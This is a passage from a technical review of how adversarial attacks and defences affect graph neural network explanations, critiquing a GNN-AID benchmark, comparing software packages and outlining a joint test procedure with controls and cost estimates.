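Lukyanov and colleagues used PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer, and their published settings suggest that the mask covered features and not edges. The settings specify a mask over node features and set the edge mask type to "None". The library's guide, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, sets an edge mask type to obtain edge scores, and the notes in Debian's *explainer.py*, a copy of the library's code, indicate that "None" applies no mask. If the listed settings are accurate, the main results do not cover explanatory edges. Lukyanov and colleagues nevertheless explain the effect of Jaccard filtering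 on sparsity by counting important edges around a node.

A small feature mask can still include most of the evidence in a paper, because each paper in a citation graph contains few of the listed words and most of its features are zero. If a paper contains 18 of Cora's 1,433 words, a mask that keeps 1% of the features could include 14 of them. The benchmark lacks the comparisons with empty and random masks that would help to distinguish such a mask from an empty explanation.

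Small masks also improve the stability score automatically. Suppose every mask value is 0 or 1. If an explanation consists of one feature and noise replaces it with another, the distance between the old and new masks is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. If an explanation has 100 features and noise replaces five of them, the distance is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The second explanation therefore seems less stable, although it kept 95% of its features.

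When the same proportion of a mask changes, the distance grows with the square root of the mask's size. On two-layer citation models, defended masks were 17–50 times smaller than undefended ones, which alone would make the distance four to seven times smaller. The measured distance was five to nine times smaller, so mask size may account for most of the improvement. On two-layer Amazon models, mask size would account for a factor of about 1.5, but the distance was 2.2–4.9 times smaller, so those explanations may really have become more stable.

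### Why seven different defences look alike

The seven methods work in very different ways but produced surprisingly similar scores. For three-layer models on citation graphs, all seven had a fidelity of 0.995 with a spread of 0.011.

The results for quantisation are the hardest to explain. Cora and CiteSeer record the absence or presence of a word as 0 or 1, and rounding to eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 changes neither value. Unless the software rescaled the features first, a quantised model on Cora should be almost the same as an undefended one. Yet the published averages imply that explanations of two-layer quantised models on Cora kept at most about 3% of the mask, compared with at least a third for undefended ones.

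Lukyanov and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. One possible cause is that the software trained or explained models differently whenever a defence was switched on. Running the same pipeline with a dummy defence that changes nothing would test this.

The Jaccard results raise a separate doubt, because the benchmark used a threshold of 0.4, far stricter than Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0. At 0.4, the filter keeps an edge between two papers with 18 words each only if they share at least 11. It probably deleted most edges in Cora and CiteSeer, so the models would have classified each paper largely by its own words.

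Lukyanov and colleagues write that SubgraphX confirmed their key conclusions. Because it was slow, they tested it only on Cora, with two GCNs and five nodes in each of five rounds. Undefended models had a stability distance of 3.340, compared with 1.553–2.450 for defended ones. Sparsity was 0.801 for undefended models and 0.382–0.519 for defended ones, which by the printed formula means that explanations of undefended models were larger.

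However, a higher sparsity score may mean a smaller explanation. The settings limited SubgraphX to five nodes per explanation. A third layer enlarges the neighbourhood, so five nodes should make up a smaller share of it. But the score rose from 0.462 for the two-layer GCN to 0.862 for the three-layer one, which would make sense if it measured the share of the neighbourhood left out of the explanation. In that case, SubgraphX gave smaller explanations for the undefended models, contrary to the main result.

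### Graphs and architectures

The benchmark also compared graphs and architectures, averaging over all the defences. Only about one in eight of the averaged runs used an undefended model, so the comparisons mostly describe defended models.

Explanations were larger and less stable on the Amazon graphs than on the citation graphs. GIN's explanations were the least stable there, with a distance of 1.469, compared with 0.481 for two-layer GraphSAGE. Lukyanov and colleagues attribute this to GIN's sensitivity to the exact structure of a neighbourhood. It may also be because GIN sums the vectors of a node's neighbours, so noise from dozens of neighbours accumulates, whereas averaging would reduce it.

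They also conclude that extra layers harm stability. On the Amazon graphs, a third layer raised GraphSAGE's distance from 0.481 to 0.921 and GCN's from 0.746 to 1.004. On the citation graphs, however, both fell slightly, GraphSAGE's from 0.300 to 0.257 and GCN's from 0.296 to 0.272.

### No attack and no accuracy

The benchmark's abstract refers to "adversarial scenarios" and its diagram includes an attack, but none of the reported experiments includes one. Apart from the defences, only the stability test changed the graphs, and it did so at random. The results therefore apply to clean graphs and cannot show whether a defence preserves an explanation under attack. Lukyanov and colleagues also did not check that the defences worked, and adaptive tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues give reason to doubt that Jaccard filtering and GNNGuard do.

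The benchmark also gives no accuracy for any model, which is a serious omission because a useless model can score very well. If a model gives every node the same class, any explanation preserves the prediction, even an empty one. An explainer with a size penalty would then return a tiny mask, which cannot change much.

Some evidence suggests that the defences did not damage the models this badly. In a separate experiment on Cora with GNN-AID, Lukyanov and colleagues measured 91% accuracy with gradient regularisation and 88% with adversarial training, compared with 90% without a defence. However, the settings may have differed, and that experiment did not include GNNGuard, distillation, quantisation or the autoencoder.

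### A study with both measurements

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, had already measured accuracy and explanations before and after an attack. They studied models that compute attention weights for a node's neighbours, and treated those weights as the explanation. The models were GAT, its revision GATv2, and a graph transformer, which adapts language models' attention mechanism to graphs. The attack added edges and neighbouring nodes to a few randomly chosen nodes.

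Their method, FGAI (Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation), replaces the ordinary attention weights $w$ with new weights $\tilde{w}$ that minimise

$$D\big(y(\tilde{w}),y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{k_1}(w,\tilde{w}) + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\|\le R} D\big(y(\tilde{w}),y(\tilde{w}+\delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\|\rho\|\le R} \mathcal{L}_{k_2}(\tilde{w},\tilde{w}+\rho).$$

Here $y$ is the model's prediction, $D$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ measures the difference between two sets of weights on their $k$ largest entries. The first two terms keep the prediction and the most important neighbours close to those of the original model. The last two limit how much either can change when the attention weights shift by up to $R$. Hu and colleagues shift the weights directly because a change to an edge, node or feature affects the explanation through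 these weights.

They compared FGAI with adversarial training and with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. These are micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal accuracy when each node has one class:

| Model and graph | Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, Amazon Photo | None | 82% | 24% |
| | Layer normalisation | 44% | 44% |
| | Adversarial training | 85% | 82% |
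| | FGAI | 87% | 86% |
| Graph transformer, Amazon Computers | None | 86% | 83% |
| | Layer normalisation | 55% | 53% |
| | Adversarial training | 37% | 37% |
| | FGAI | 88% | 87% |

To test the explanations, Hu and colleagues deleted up to half of the edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest attention weights. If the weights are a good explanation, deleting high-attention edges should reduce accuracy more. For the attacked GAT with adversarial training, each additional 10% of edges deleted reduced accuracy on initially correct nodes by about 11 percentage points when high-attention edges were deleted first, and by 4 points when low-attention edges were. With FGAI, the reductions were 12 and 2 points. Without a defence, deleting low-attention edges made the attacked GAT more accurate, so its attention weights no longer identified the edges that mattered.

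For GAT, adversarial training preserved both accuracy and a useful explanation, although FGAI did somewhat better. The graph transformer on Amazon Computers shows why measuring stability alone can mislead. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 37% before and after the attack, and deleting edges changed almost nothing, probably because it gave nearly every node the same class. Layer normalisation on GAT is a milder example. It had the most stable predictions in the Amazon Photo test but only about half the accuracy of the better methods.

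*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) later examined robust training as a way to improve explainers. It introduced STORE, an iterative framework that makes targeted changes to the graph while preserving important substructures. With a GCN, STORE brought the output of five explainers closer to the known correct explanations on most datasets, measured by AUC over ten runs. It also outperformed the baselines on versions of fidelity designed to reduce the out-of-distribution problem. These results support the idea that a certain kind of robust training can help explainers, but they don't show that defences such as Jaccard filtering or quantisation do.

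### Combining defences against poisoning and evasion

Szyller and Asokan found that protection methods for image models can conflict. In their GNN-AID paper, Lukyanov and colleagues tested whether the same happens with graph models, measuring accuracy but not explanations. They combined Jaccard filtering with either adversarial training or gradient regularisation on Cora and averaged the results over 15 runs.

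The poisoning attack was the Contrastive Loss Gradient Attack (CLGA), which needs no labels. CLGA makes two altered versions of the graph and computes a vector for every node in each. Its contrastive loss is low when a node's two vectors are similar to each other and different from those of other nodes. CLGA uses the gradient of this loss to choose an edge to add or delete, then repeats the process on the resulting graph.

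As a simplified example, suppose a node's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to its own counterpart in the other version and 0.1 to the vector for one other node. A common form of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}} = 0.37.$$

If an attacker adds an edge that makes both similarities 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69. The model can no longer use these vectors to distinguish which two belong to the same node, and a classifier trained on such a graph is likely to mix up nodes too.

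Lukyanov and colleagues used PGD as the evasion attack. GNN-AID's version of PGD can change either features or edges, and they do not specify in the main text which it changed here. They first altered the graph with CLGA, then applied Jaccard filtering, then the evasion defence during training, and finally PGD.

| Attack | Evasion defence | Accuracy without Jaccard | Accuracy with Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
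| None | None | 90% | 82% |
| | Adversarial training | 88% | 81% |
| | Gradient regularisation | 91% | 80% |
| PGD | None | 57% | 46% |
| | Adversarial training | 78% | 69% |
| | Gradient regularisation | 70% | 63% |
| CLGA | None | 67% | 76% |
| | Adversarial training | Not tested | 67% |
| | Gradient regularisation | Not tested | 61% |

Each defence helped against the attack it was meant for, but Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that the defences conflict. Under PGD, adversarial training raised accuracy from 57% to 78%, but adding Jaccard filtering lowered it to 69%. Under CLGA, Jaccard filtering raised accuracy from 67% to 76%, but adding adversarial training cancelled the gain. Adding gradient regularisation instead left accuracy lower than with no defence.

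The PGD results can be explained without a conflict between the defences. Jaccard filtering lowered accuracy by the same 7–11 points with no attack and under PGD. Adversarial training added 21 points without the filter and 23 with it, and gradient regularisation added 13 without it and 17 with it, so the filter did not make either less effective. The simplest explanation is that this version of the filter removed too many useful edges. Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0 hardly affected clean accuracy, so a lower threshold might avoid most of the loss.

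The evidence for a conflict is better under CLGA. With the filter in place, adding adversarial training lowered accuracy by one point on the clean graph but nine on the poisoned one. Adding gradient regularisation lowered it by two and 15 points, respectively. But two combinations in the table were not tested, so these methods may do badly on any poisoned graph, with or without a filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned that adversarial training on a poisoned graph may reinforce the attack. If adversarial training alone lowered accuracy under CLGA from 67% to about 58%, the filter would not be responsible for the loss.

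The model was 57% accurate under both attacks with one combination of defences and 42% with the other. Lukyanov and colleagues write that neither combination effectively countered the combined threat, but they report no result for an undefended model under both attacks. PGD alone had lowered the undefended model's accuracy to 57%, and poisoning its training graph as well would probably lower it further. The better combination may therefore have helped, but it is impossible to tell whether the worse one did.

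## Software for testing robustness and explanations together

To find out how a defence changes explanations under attack, a researcher has to run attacks, defences and explainers on the same trained model. Most open-source packages supply only one or two of the three. Combining packages requires converting models and graphs between them, and small mismatches, such as different ways of counting undirected edges, can distort the results.

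### The packages compared

Lukianov and colleagues (2026) compare GNN-AID, their Python framework for this kind of experiment, with seven other tools and conclude that no other framework combines explanation, attack and defence for GNNs. The table below uses their counts but corrects two entries that differ from the packages' own documentation. An asterisk marks a count that comes only from their table.

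| Package | Explainers | Attacks | Defences | Interface | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Geometric (PyG) | 6 | 2 | 0* | Python | Active |
| DGL | At least 3 | 0* | 0* | Python | NVIDIA withdrew support in 2025 |
| DIG | 8* | 0* | 0* | Python | Unclear |
| DeepRobust | 0* | 12* | 13* | Python | Unclear |
| GreatX | 0* | 18* | 17* | Python | Unclear |
| GraphFramEx | 15* | 0* | 0* | Python | Unclear |
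| GraphXAI | Several | None known | None known | Python | Unclear |
| Benchmark by Ngo and colleagues | 0 | 7 | 9 | Research code | Paper from 2026 |
| InteractiveGNNExplainer | 2 | Edits by hand | 0 | Web | Paper from 2025 |
| GNN-AID | 10* | 12* | 9* | Python and web | Paper from March 2026 |

The more important correction concerns PyG, the library on which GNN-AID is built. Lukianov and colleagues' table lists five explainers and no attacks for PyG. The five explainers are in the *torch_geometric.explain* module: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask, one that uses a model's attention weights, and one based on Captum, a general library of explanation methods for PyTorch. But PyG's *torch_geometric.contrib* module adds a sixth explainer and two attacks, PR-BCD and a greedy version called GR-BCD. PR-BCD was already in the source code for PyG 2.3.0, so the table was wrong when it was published.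 PyG's developers warn that everything in *torch_geometric.contrib* is experimental and may change.

The sixth explainer, PGMExplainer, randomly changes the features of nodes around the target, 100 times by default. It then uses a chi-squared test to find the nodes whose changes tend to coincide with a changed prediction. It scores nodes, so it cannot produce an edge mask.

DGL (Deep Graph Library) has at least three explainers, although Lukianov and colleagues count only one. It includes versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, as well as *HeteroSubgraphX*, which adapts SubgraphX to graphs with several types of node and edge. DGL is nevertheless a poor choice for a new project. NVIDIA's *DGL Release 25.08* ends support for the company's ready-made DGL installations and recommends moving to PyG. The developers of cuGraph, a library for graph computation on GPUs, also plan no more work for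 DGL, according to RAPIDS's *Graph Neural Network Support*. The newest post in DGL's news feed (2024) is from August 2024.

GreatX offers the most attacks and defences. Its documentation, which still uses the package's old name, GraphWar, covers node injection, backdoors and attacks that rewire edges. DeepRobust is the main alternative. Neither has explainers, so a researcher would have to export the altered graphs and run explainers on them in another package. GraphXAI is most useful for its synthetic graphs with known explanations.

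A package may also include many methods but few that suit a particular test. Lukyanov and colleagues described eight explainers in the 2025 version of GNN-AID, but only three score edges and would suit an experiment on explanatory edges: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask. PyG also provides all three. Of the others, SubgraphX, Zorro and PGMExplainer select or score nodes, and ProtGNN returns typical examples of a class. NeuronAnalysis describes what a single neuron in the GNN responds to, using logical combinations of conditions such as "this node is a carbon atom" and "this node has more than five neighbours".

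### The order of a GNN-AID experiment

A GNN-AID dataset consists of a graph, or a set of graphs, and a separate choice of features, labels and task. The same social network can therefore serve for classifying people and for predicting missing links. The user assembles a GNN from blocks, each with a graph convolution or an ordinary layer, and can add normalisation, an activation function and dropout. A component called the model manager then trains the model and runs the attacks and defences in a fixed order:

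1. A poisoning attack alters the training data.
2. A poisoning defence, such as Jaccard filtering, tries to repair them.
3. The model trains in batches. An evasion defence can act before each batch, as adversarial training does when it adds altered examples, or after the loss has been computed, as gradient regularisation does.
4. An evasion attack alters the data selected for testing.
5. The model manager measures accuracy and other metrics on the altered data.
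6. A separate interpretation module explains the trained model.

Users can switch each attack or defence on or off independently, as in the experiment that combined Jaccard filtering with adversarial training. They can also insert their own functions to change how the model behaves or trains.

The fixed order limits the information available to an attack. In the published algorithm, the poisoning attack receives only the training data, and the defence is applied afterwards. An attack designed to counter the defence would therefore need its own copy of it to test changes against. The evasion attack in step 4 receives the trained model, whose weights reflect any adversarial training.

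Jaccard filtering runs only in step 2, before training. If the evasion attack then adds edges between dissimilar nodes, the published algorithm does not remove them. A real defender might filter the graph every time the model is used, which would remove many of these edges. A test that follows the published order could therefore underestimate how well the filter works against an ordinary evasion attack.

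The published algorithm returns the trained model and its metrics but not the altered graph, so a researcher who wants to compare explanations before and after an attack should save both graphs and check which one the explainer receives. The accuracy in step 5 is also measured on the altered data, so measuring accuracy on the clean graph requires a second evaluation.

### Adding methods, and working without code

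GNN-AID has three base classes, `Attacker`, `Defender` and `Explainer`, which are templates that define the functions a method must provide. `Attacker` and `Defender` each have more specific versions for poisoning, evasion and privacy. To add a method, a programmer writes a new class based on the right template and replaces the functions that differ. For a self-explaining model, the programmer must also specify which architectures it works with.

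Some of the built-in methods had to be adapted in this way. Q-Attack, for instance, was designed to mislead algorithms that find communities in a network. It removes an edge between a node and its own community and adds one to another community, so the total number of edges stays the same. A genetic algorithm chooses the edges by how much they reduce modularity, a measure of how clearly a graph divides into communities. Because most GNN tasks have no community labels, GNN-AID uses the GNN's predicted classes instead.

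The web interface offers most of the same functions without programming. After choosing a dataset and training a model, a user can inspect each layer's weights and each node's scores, run an explainer, or configure attacks and defences. One published example shows a MUTAG molecule in the centre, with a ProtGNN prototype highlighted beside it. Lukyanov and colleagues suggest using the interface for teaching, where students could watch the predictions on small graphs change during training.

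GNN-AID also saves models and explanations so that researchers can return to them. The script in its *Interpreting a GNN Model* tutorial trains a model on Cora, explains the model's prediction for one paper with GNNExplainer and saves the result automatically. The *Poisoning attacks and defense* tutorial uses the CLGA attack to lower a GIN's accuracy on Cora from 84% to 67% in about three minutes. Jaccard filtering then raises accuracy to 71%. Neither tutorial explains a prediction on an attacked graph, although GNN-AID contains the parts needed to do so.

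Installing GNN-AID may take some work. Lukyanov and colleagues' installation guide requires Python 3.11 or later and recommends Ubuntu, with Docker for other systems. If the normal installation fails, the guide refers users to components built for PyTorch 2.0.0. Version 2.8 of PyG supports only PyTorch 2.9 to 2.12 and no longer uses two of those components. A researcher who wants both GNN-AID and the newest PyG features should probably install the two in separate environments and transfer graphs as files.

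### What GNN-AID gained by 2026

In May 2025, GNN-AID had eight explainers, seven attacks and seven defences. The version in the AAAI conference paper that Lukianov and colleagues published in March 2026 has ten explainers, 12 attacks and nine defences. The paper does not name the new methods.

Some of the additions probably concern privacy. In 2025, the developers planned to add membership inference, an attack used to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. The project now has a tutorial on privacy attacks and defences.

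The 2025 paper stated that GNN-AID did not support counterfactual explanations or attacks on explanations, and neither the 2026 paper nor the project's current guide mentions either one. Attacks on explanations would also be awkward to add, because GNN-AID always runs attacks before the interpretation module. A programmer would have to call an `Explainer` from inside an `Attacker`.

Zhang and colleagues have published the code for ATEX-CF, a counterfactual method. The code for GXAttack is also public. Using either with GNN-AID would require an adapter that passes the trained model and the graph to that method.

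### Editing a graph by hand

*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) presents a web application for exploring one prediction at a time. It loads a trained GCN or GAT for Cora, CiteSeer or Amazon Photo and shows the graph, the node's features and the classes of its neighbours. Users can add or remove nodes and edges. After each change, the application reruns the model and, if a node is selected, updates that node's GNNExplainer explanation. For a GAT, it also shows the attention weights.

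In one example, a GCN classified a theory paper in Cora as a paper on neural networks. It had put three of the paper's four neighbours in the same class, and deleting the edge to one of these three corrected the prediction. Singh and Mukherjea take this as support for GNNExplainer, which had given the edge a high score. But GNNExplainer gave the four edges scores of 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73, so it barely distinguished between them. Deleting each of the other edges in turn would show whether the chosen edge affected the prediction more than the others.

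The application is useful for this kind of check and for learning how sensitive a prediction is. It has no automated attacks or defences, and rerunning the model after every edit can be slow on large graphs. A new node gets features copied from a template or set to zero, so it may be less realistic than one a real attacker would add. Singh and Mukherjea evaluated the application through examples and did not test whether it helped users reach better conclusions.

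### A joint test, starting with splits and settings

None of these packages runs a complete test of how attacks and defences affect both predictions and explanations. The procedure below uses an evasion attack on Cora to compare an undefended GCN with one that has a Jaccard filter. Evasion is the simpler case because the weights stay the same, so retraining cannot cause a change in the explanation.

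Ngo and colleagues' protocol is a good starting point. They tune each model on the clean graph and train three copies for each of five random splits. Every model uses the same splits, each with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Training stops when validation results no longer improve.

PyG supplies the dataset and the GNN layers. The loop that tries settings can follow Ngo and colleagues' pseudocode, but their scoring rule needs a correction. In the pseudocode, they give a target a score of 1 if the model still classifies it correctly, then label the average score the attack's success rate. The misclassification rate they describe in the text is one minus that average.

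Their choice of 50 target nodes per model also needs adapting. If the filtered and unfiltered models classify different nodes correctly, they would get different targets, and a difference in the results might come from the nodes rather than the filtering. It is better to choose nodes that both models classify correctly, with similar numbers from each range of degrees, for instance one neighbour, two or three, four to seven, and eight or more. This selection requires new code.

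Before any attack, the researcher should measure both models' accuracy on all test nodes and compare it with the accuracy of an ordinary network that ignores the edges. If the filter has removed so many edges that the filtered model is only as accurate as this network, stable explanations would be unsurprising.

### Attacking the defended model

PyG's version of PR-BCD can attack one node or many. By default, it runs for 125 rounds and draws new pairs of nodes in the first 100. The model must accept a weight for each edge and be differentiable with respect to those weights. PyG's GCN layer meets these requirements, but its GAT layer needs changes.

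The Jaccard filter normally runs before the model, where PR-BCD would not see it. The researcher should therefore put it inside the model. For each edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the combined model receives a weight $w_{uv}$ and passes on

$$w'_{uv} = \begin{cases} w_{uv} & \text{if } J_{uv} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Changing the weight of an edge that the filter would delete now has no effect, so that edge's gradient is zero and PR-BCD will favour edges that pass the filter. The user has to write these few lines of code, but they make the attack adaptive because it optimises against the defence being tested.

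Many of the random pairs that PR-BCD examines will still be useless. If each paper had 18 of Cora's 1,433 words and all words were equally common, about 80% of pairs would share no words. The real figure is lower because some words are more common than others, but using a larger block or drawing only pairs that pass the filter may still help.

Other defences need more work. For GNNGuard, for example, the researcher would have to rewrite the calculation that blocks gradients, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did. PyG already provides the $\tanh$ margin loss for attacks on many nodes, but its default loss is a margin between class probabilities.

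The researcher should also try attacks designed for the undefended GCN. GreatX includes Nettack, FGA and SGA, and GNN-AID includes Nettack and Metattack. The result for each target and budget is the graph that does the most damage to the defended model, whichever attack produced it. The test should include both a fixed budget and one proportional to degree, since they can lead to different conclusions about well-connected nodes.

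### Explaining the same nodes before and after

PyG's `Explainer` class can run GNNExplainer on the clean and altered graphs with the same settings. Three of those settings need attention.

The edge mask type should be "object", which gives every edge its own score, instead of the default "None".

The explanation type matters if the attack has changed the predicted class. With the type "model", PyG explains the class that the model predicts on the graph it receives. The explanation before the attack would then be for the correct class and the one after it for the wrong class, so some difference between them is desirable. To find out what still supports the original class, the researcher can choose the type "phenomenon" and supply that class as the target. Reporting both types helps readers distinguish differences that come from explaining another class from changes in the explanation for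 the original class.

PyG's mask has two scores for each undirected edge, one per direction, so keeping the top ten scores may return as few as five distinct edges. Averaging the two scores for each edge before choosing the top edges avoids this. An attack that adds or deletes edges can also change the positions of other edges in PyG's list, so the comparison should identify each edge by its two nodes.

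PyG can compute fidelity, agreement with a known explanation, and the combined score from GraphFramEx. It has no built-in measure of stability or of consistency between runs, so researchers must write these short calculations themselves.

### Changing the explanation with the class held fixed

The next attack starts again from the clean graph and tries to change the explanation without changing the model's predicted class. None of the packages in the table is known to include one. GXAttack's public code is the closest starting point, but it targets PGExplainer, and its published tests used synthetic graphs with at most about 1,000 nodes.

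To use PyG's PR-BCD against an explainer, a researcher would have to modify the attack itself so that every round runs the explainer on the altered graph. A different loss function would not be enough, because PyG passes it only the predictions, the labels and a list of target nodes, so it cannot measure the explainer's mask. Running the explainer every round is practical for PGExplainer, which computes a mask in one pass. GNNExplainer optimises a mask over hundreds of rounds, so the deduction-based attack described earlier, which estimates the result, is probably a better choice.

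Like the deduction-based attack, the new attack should keep the original explanatory edges in the graph and leave the predicted class unchanged. It should also record how much the probability of that class changed, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.51 preserves the class but may mean the model is using quite different evidence.

To judge whether the new explanation is wrong, the researcher can compare the old and new explanatory edges on the altered graph, as described earlier. PyG's `get_masked_prediction` function runs the model with a chosen mask and returns the predictions needed for this comparison. For the defended model, the mask must apply to the combined model that includes the filter, because otherwise the test might count edges that the filter had already deleted.

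### Random changes, new seeds and a random explainer

Some differences between explanations would appear even without an attack, so the test needs the two controls described earlier. The first runs the explainer repeatedly on the clean graph. The second makes the same number of changes as the attack, but at random and without changing the predicted class.

The random changes must be close to the target, because changes made anywhere in the graph would rarely affect its neighbourhood, and almost any attack would seem strong by comparison. On Cora's largest connected component, for example, only about one in 1,240 random pairs of nodes includes a given target. GNN-AID's RandomPoison attack is unsuitable for this comparison because it removes a percentage of edges from the whole graph and adds none.

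If $E_r(G)$ is the set of explanatory edges from run $r$ on graph $G$, the average difference between explanations of $G$ and $G'$ over $R$ runs each is

$$D(G,G') = 1-\frac{1}{R^2}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{s=1}^{R}\frac{|E_r(G)\cap E_s(G')|}{|E_r(G)\cup E_s(G')|}.$$

For repeated runs on one graph, the average should leave out the comparison of each run with itself. Suppose explanations differ by 0.25 between runs on the clean graph, by 0.35 after random changes and by 0.60 after the attack. The attacker's choice of changes then adds 0.25 beyond the effect of random changes, which is less than half of the 0.60. If repeated runs on the clean graph already differ by 0.80, an attack can add little, and the explainer is too inconsistent for the comparison to be useful.

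PyG also includes `DummyExplainer`, which returns random scores without using the model. If its accuracy on graphs with known explanations falls as much as GNNExplainer's, the drop may come from the altered graph or the scoring method, as it partly did in the GXAttack experiments.

The dummy defence suggested earlier is an equally useful control. A programmer could write one in GNN-AID as a `Defender` that returns its input unchanged.

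Poisoning experiments need one more control because the attack changes the model's weights as well as the graph. Retraining on the clean graph with a different seed shows how much explanations vary between equally valid models. The comparison should then use explanations from several models trained on the clean graph and several trained on the poisoned graph.

### Results for each degree

A defence might protect papers with one citation and do nothing for heavily cited ones, or the reverse, and an overall average could hide this difference. Researchers should therefore report accuracy, misclassification under attack, fidelity and the differences between explanations separately for each range of node degrees. The packages do not do this automatically, so researchers must save each node's degree with its results.

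The size of a node's neighbourhood also changes how much two explanations overlap by chance. Two explanations that each keep $k$ of $n$ edges at random share $k^2/n$ edges on average. If each keeps six edges, they share three when there are 12 to choose from, but only 0.3 when there are 120. GNNExplainer may therefore seem much more stable at nodes with few neighbours even if its scores are no better there. Running `DummyExplainer` on the same nodes gives the right baseline for each neighbourhood size.

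With 50 targets and four groups, each group has only about 12 nodes. A misclassification rate measured on 12 nodes can have a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. Five splits would reduce the error to about six points if they supplied 60 different nodes per group. But each test set contains 80% of the graph, so the few nodes with the highest degrees will appear in most of the five. The researcher should count each repeated node once when estimating the error, or combine the highest-degree groups.

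Nodes should be grouped by their degree in the clean graph. If an attack adds two edges to a node with one neighbour, the node's degree becomes three, and using the new value would move the node to another group just because of the attack.

### Running costs

Explaining predictions is likely to take longer than training the models. Five splits, with three trained copies per split and 50 targets per copy, give 750 cases per model, or 1,500 for the undefended and defended models. Each case needs explanations for four graphs: the clean graph, one altered to attack the prediction, one altered to attack the explanation, and one changed at random. Running the explainer five times on each graph brings the total to 30,000 explanations.

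The rough estimates for running these one after another are based on the times Yuan and colleagues report for molecules with about 25 atoms. The last row uses the one to three days per node that Lukyanov and colleagues report for SubgraphX and Zorro on the Amazon graphs.

| Explainer and data | Time per explanation | Time for 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer, molecules | 0.02 seconds, after training | 10 minutes, plus training |
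| GNNExplainer, molecules | 16 seconds | 5.6 days |
| SubgraphX, molecules | 78 seconds | 27 days |
| SubgraphX or Zorro, Amazon graphs | 1–3 days | 82–246 years |

PGExplainer's training would take longer than its explanations. At 362 seconds per run, training it with five seeds for each of the 30 GNNs would take about 15 hours. The estimates for GNNExplainer and SubgraphX could be too high or too low for Cora, because its neighbourhoods vary greatly in size. Running explanations in parallel would shorten all these times.

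The table leaves out the computing time for the attacks. With a budget of two edges, the deduction-based attack needs up to three more explanations per case. For 1,500 cases, those 4,500 extra explanations would take up to about 20 hours with GNNExplainer. Counterfactuals would be slower. ATEX-CF needed two minutes per node on Chameleon, and at that rate, explaining each case once on a single version of the graph would take about 50 hours.

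Testing poisoning attacks on single nodes also requires retraining the model for each target, because each attack produces a different graph. The same 1,500 cases would therefore need 1,500 more training runs for each attack and budget, not counting repeats with new seeds.

A researcher could start with PGExplainer and GNNExplainer on Cora, then use SubgraphX to check a few nodes from each degree range. On the Amazon graphs, running SubgraphX on five nodes, twice before and twice after an attack, produces 20 explanations and would occupy one machine for 20 to 60 days.
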